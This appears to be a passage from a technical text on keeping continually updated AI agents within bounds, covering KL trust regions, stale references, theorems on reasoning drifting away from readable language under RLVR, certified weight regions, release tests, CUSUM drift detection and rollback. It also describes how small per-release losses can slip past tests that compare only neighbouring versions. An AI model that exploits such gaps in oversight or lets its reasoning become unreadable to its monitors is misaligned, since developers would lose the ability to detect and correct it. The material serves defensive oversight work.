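Language models write answers one token at a time, and many training methods limit how much each token's probabilities can change. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A divergence limit of 0.001 per token therefore allows a total of 0.5 over a 500-token answer, and the probability of any event can then change by up to 0.5. Keeping the total divergence within 0.02 would require an average of at most 0.00004 per token.

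*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a guarantee of improvement whose error term depends on the length of the answer. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that changes to early tokens matter more, because they affect everything that follows. It proposes a cumulative budget for changes over the answer so far, weighted by token position.

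Common methods such as PPO and GRPO don't enforce a limit on divergence. They clip the ratio between the new and old probabilities of sampled tokens, which the same paper describes as a heuristic approximation. If divergence exceeds the limit, dropping the worst tokens from the training loss doesn't bring it back within the limit. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this changes the direction of the update but leaves the two models as far apart as before. The paper proposes excluding the whole answer from the loss instead.

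All these methods compare the new model with the version that generated the training data. That version changes as the agent is updated, so the drift they allow can add up over updates as well as over tokens. A deployed agent therefore still needs a fixed reference to limit its total drift.

### When the reference is out of date

A limit measured from a fixed reference can prevent useful changes when the world has changed. Suppose the released version of the assistant with two search tools uses tool B for 10% of searches, and B then improves until it succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 80% for tool A. With a KL limit of 0.02, the assistant can raise its use of B only to 16.5%, so its success rate is 12.5 percentage points lower than if it always used B. Using B for 95% of searches would require a limit of about 2, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound.

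The developers could replace the reference with a newer version and measure the limit from there. Each renewal adds 0.1 to the possible change since release, so after nine renewals the total limit is 1. Renewal on a fixed schedule therefore lets the total limit keep growing, as the per-update limit does, but more slowly.

It seems safer to renew the reference only when independent evidence, such as a trial of both tools on randomly chosen searches, shows that the target has changed. The agent reaching its limit isn't enough evidence, since biased feedback would have the same effect. The new reference should also pass a full set of tests against the original release, which the developers should keep for later comparisons.

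### Theorems on language drift

Some reasoning models write text that people can hardly follow before they give an answer. In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, published three theorems about how far this can go. They compare reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a correct final answer and ignores the reasoning, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples of reasoning and answers. They define language drift as KL(human language‖model), averaged over prompts, and prove that:

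- under RLVR, drift can exceed any limit even if the expected reward never falls;
- under supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, drift has a finite limit if the model's fit to the data never gets worse;
- for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward.

The proofs assume a finite vocabulary and finite lengths. They also assume that human language, the fine-tuning data and the models give every possible output a nonzero probability.

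For the RLVR theorem, Sullivan and Koller mix the starting model with an ideal one that writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, then always gives the best answer. As the starting model's share shrinks towards zero, drift grows without limit while the reward doesn't fall. This proves that such a series of models exists, but not that training would produce it. They note that RLVR permits drift but doesn't by itself cause it.

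Their measure of drift is also an imperfect guide to readability because it depends heavily on outputs that the model has almost stopped producing. If a model writes gibberish 99% of the time and behaves as it did at the start the other 1%, its drift is at most ln 100 (about 4.6) higher than at the start. A perfectly readable model can have arbitrarily high drift if it almost never writes something that people occasionally write.

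Sullivan and Koller's definition of RLVR requires only that the reward never falls, and includes no KL penalty. If training instead never lowers the reward minus the usual penalty, KL(model‖reference) is at most 1/γ, but their measure takes the divergence in the opposite direction. Dropping a very rare output adds almost nothing to the penalty, yet makes their measure infinite. The RLVR theorem therefore still holds under the usual penalty as long as some output is rare enough that dropping it lowers the penalized reward by less than training has raised it.

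By Pinsker's inequality, a strong enough penalty limits how often the model writes gibberish, even though the drift measure remains unbounded. A penalty on KL(reference‖model) would bound the drift measure too, by the same argument that Sullivan and Koller use for fine-tuning.

The limit for fine-tuning is finite but may be very large. It includes the largest ratio between an output's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. If a 256-token output is twice as likely per token in human language as in the training data, its ratio is about 10⁷⁷. The theorem also requires a fixed dataset, so an agent that fine-tunes on new data every week gets a new limit every week.

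The theorem on reward doesn't show that better answers require less readable reasoning. The highest reward requires a model that always gives the answer most likely to be correct, which counts as infinite drift. But if people answer correctly 90% of the time, a model that gets only 0.1% of answers wrong and otherwise writes as they do has a drift of 0.37. With one wrong answer in a million, its drift is still only 1.06. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't establish how steep the trade-off is, and they did not test this theorem.

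The experiments trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Other small models then predicted the final answer from part of the reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, this was harder after RLVR than after fine-tuning, even when the two versions had similar accuracy. For Qwen, which could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, the difference was almost zero. The RLVR method, DAPO, normally has no KL penalty, so the experiments don't show how much a penalty would help.

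*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) gives a more reassuring theorem about RLVR. The optimal policy in this theorem only reweights the base model's answers according to their chance of success, which rules out the arbitrary changes in wording that Sullivan and Koller's proof uses. The change in safety depends on how closely safety and success are related, and is zero if they are independent.

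### Certified regions of weights

A limit on weights can be useful if someone has checked every model within it. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a range for each weight so that every model within these ranges meets a specification, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task.

To check a box, the method passes ranges of weights through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose that in the earlier two-weight network, which predicts the product of its weights, one weight can be between 0.9 and 1.1 and the other between 2.7 and 3.3. The prediction must then lie between 2.43 and 3.63. If the worst output in that range is acceptable, so is every model in the box. After each update, projection returns the weights to the box. The specification then holds regardless of the new data or training method, although with a finite test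 sample it holds only with a chosen probability.

The method is difficult to scale because the calculated ranges become much wider than the true ones in deep networks, so the early layers may have almost no room to change. The only network that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified in full had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. For a standard image classifier and for text embeddings from large language models, they certified only the final layers. Training the small network on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary gradient descent.

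Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning agents in small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes. They list every state where some action is unsafe, then find a box of weights where the agent's preferred action is safe in all those states. Agents whose weights stayed in the box remained safe on the original task while they learned a new one. A soft penalty on changes to important weights didn't always keep agents safe, because a strong enough reward can outweigh a penalty. The guarantee assumes that the agent always takes its preferred action, so it doesn't cover a language model that samples its answers at random.

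In language models, certified regions include more weights but still only a tiny fraction of the total. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) selects individual weights instead of setting one distance limit for all of them, because a single sensitive weight can make the whole region within that distance unsafe. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, the method certified 27,550 weights in the output layer. Any combination of these weights can be set to zero or have their signs reversed. Tests on 8,192 new pieces of text put the chance that any permitted combination would change a required prediction at no more than 0.26%. For 21,874 weights in SmolLM2-1.7B, the limit was 0.29%. These edits are useful for compressing a model but leave little room for learning, since they cover about 0.0004% of OLMoE's weights and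 allow only a few values for each.

A simpler condition works for one input at a time. A classifier's decision can't change if its score for the chosen class exceeds every other score by more than twice the largest change in any score. *SHIELD* (2025) uses a version of this condition but describes enforcing it on every sample at every step as too computationally demanding. Developers could still check it on a few hundred critical inputs before a release.

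### Release tests

For large models, developers mostly rely on tests of each new version. Suppose a test compares each version with the previous one and allows a loss of one percentage point. Forty versions in a row could each lose half a point and pass, for a total loss of 20 points. A test that compared each version with the originally released version, with the same tolerance, would reject the third, which is 1.5 points worse.

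This works only if the test can measure such small losses. Liu and colleagues' method eventually fills the space within the cells, and the operator must then round the weights again to make room for more learning. After one such renewal, scores on four standard tests changed by −1.3, −2.0, −1.5 and +1.3 points, each within one standard error. Over five renewals, the average loss was 0.80 ± 0.24 points per renewal, which is unlikely to be chance. If the loss continued at that rate, scores would fall by 20 points over 25 renewals, although each loss could look harmless.

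Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give a correction for sampling error that also suits release tests. For N independent test items, the measured failure rate must be below the permitted one by at least

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where β is the accepted probability of passing a version that should fail. With 10,000 items and β = 1%, this margin is 1.5 points. An agent with 144 releases a month gets 144 chances to pass by luck. To keep the probability of any wrong pass at 1% over the whole month, the developers need a margin of 2.2 points. The correction doesn't hold if they keep adjusting the training until a version passes the same items, so they need a regular supply of new ones.

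### Detecting slow losses

A sequential test combines evidence from many small comparisons. Suppose the developers run both the released and current versions on a random sample of requests, and count only the requests where exactly one version succeeds. They start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.2 whenever only the released version succeeds, and multiply it by 0.8 whenever only the current one does.

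If the two versions are equally good, the score is a martingale, meaning its expected change is zero. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so the developers can check it after every request without raising the risk of a false alarm above 1%. If the versions differ on 5% of requests and the current one does worse on 60% of those, its success rate is one percentage point lower. The score then takes about 229 disagreements, or 4,600 requests, to reach 100.

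This test becomes slow to detect a loss after a long period without one. After 1,000 disagreements between equally good versions, the score is typically around one billionth, and detecting the same one-point loss would then take about 25,000 requests. Plain RLS has the same problem.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the score fall below 1. This makes false alarms inevitable in the long run, so the threshold must be higher. With a threshold of 10,000, false alarms occur on average no more than once per 200,000 requests, and a one-point loss takes about 9,100 requests to detect, however long the quiet period before it.

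The size of the multipliers determines which losses the test can detect. With 1.2 and 0.8, a lasting loss of less than half a point may go unnoticed indefinitely. Multipliers of 1.05 and 0.95 lower this threshold to about an eighth of a point but take longer to detect larger losses, so it makes sense to run several tests side by side. Each should keep the original release as its baseline. If the developers restarted the score at every release and compared only neighbouring versions, a series of small losses would hardly raise it.

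### Rollback

When a test fails, the developers can restore an earlier version. If a fault appeared at one release and persisted, they can find that release by testing the middle version, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. For 144 versions, this takes at most eight tests if each test detects the fault reliably.

Some methods allow the original weights to be restored exactly. Liu and colleagues store each update as a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released weights. They checked that all the constrained weights, up to 24 billion in the largest model, still rounded to their original levels, and found only isolated exceptions. The updated model still behaves differently from the released one. In one series of six updates, its score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell by 8.2 points after the first update.

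If the agent also learns outside its weights, developers who restore earlier weights need matching copies of its memory, its system prompt and any running estimates that set the gain. They also have to deal with the feedback the agent collected while it was faulty, because training on it again could bring the fault back.

Rollback limits how long a fault lasts, but not how much harm it does in the meantime. It can't recall a message the agent has sent or undo a payment it has made. The restored version may also serve users worse than it did before the agent began to learn, for example if it writes 100-word answers and they have got used to 300 words.
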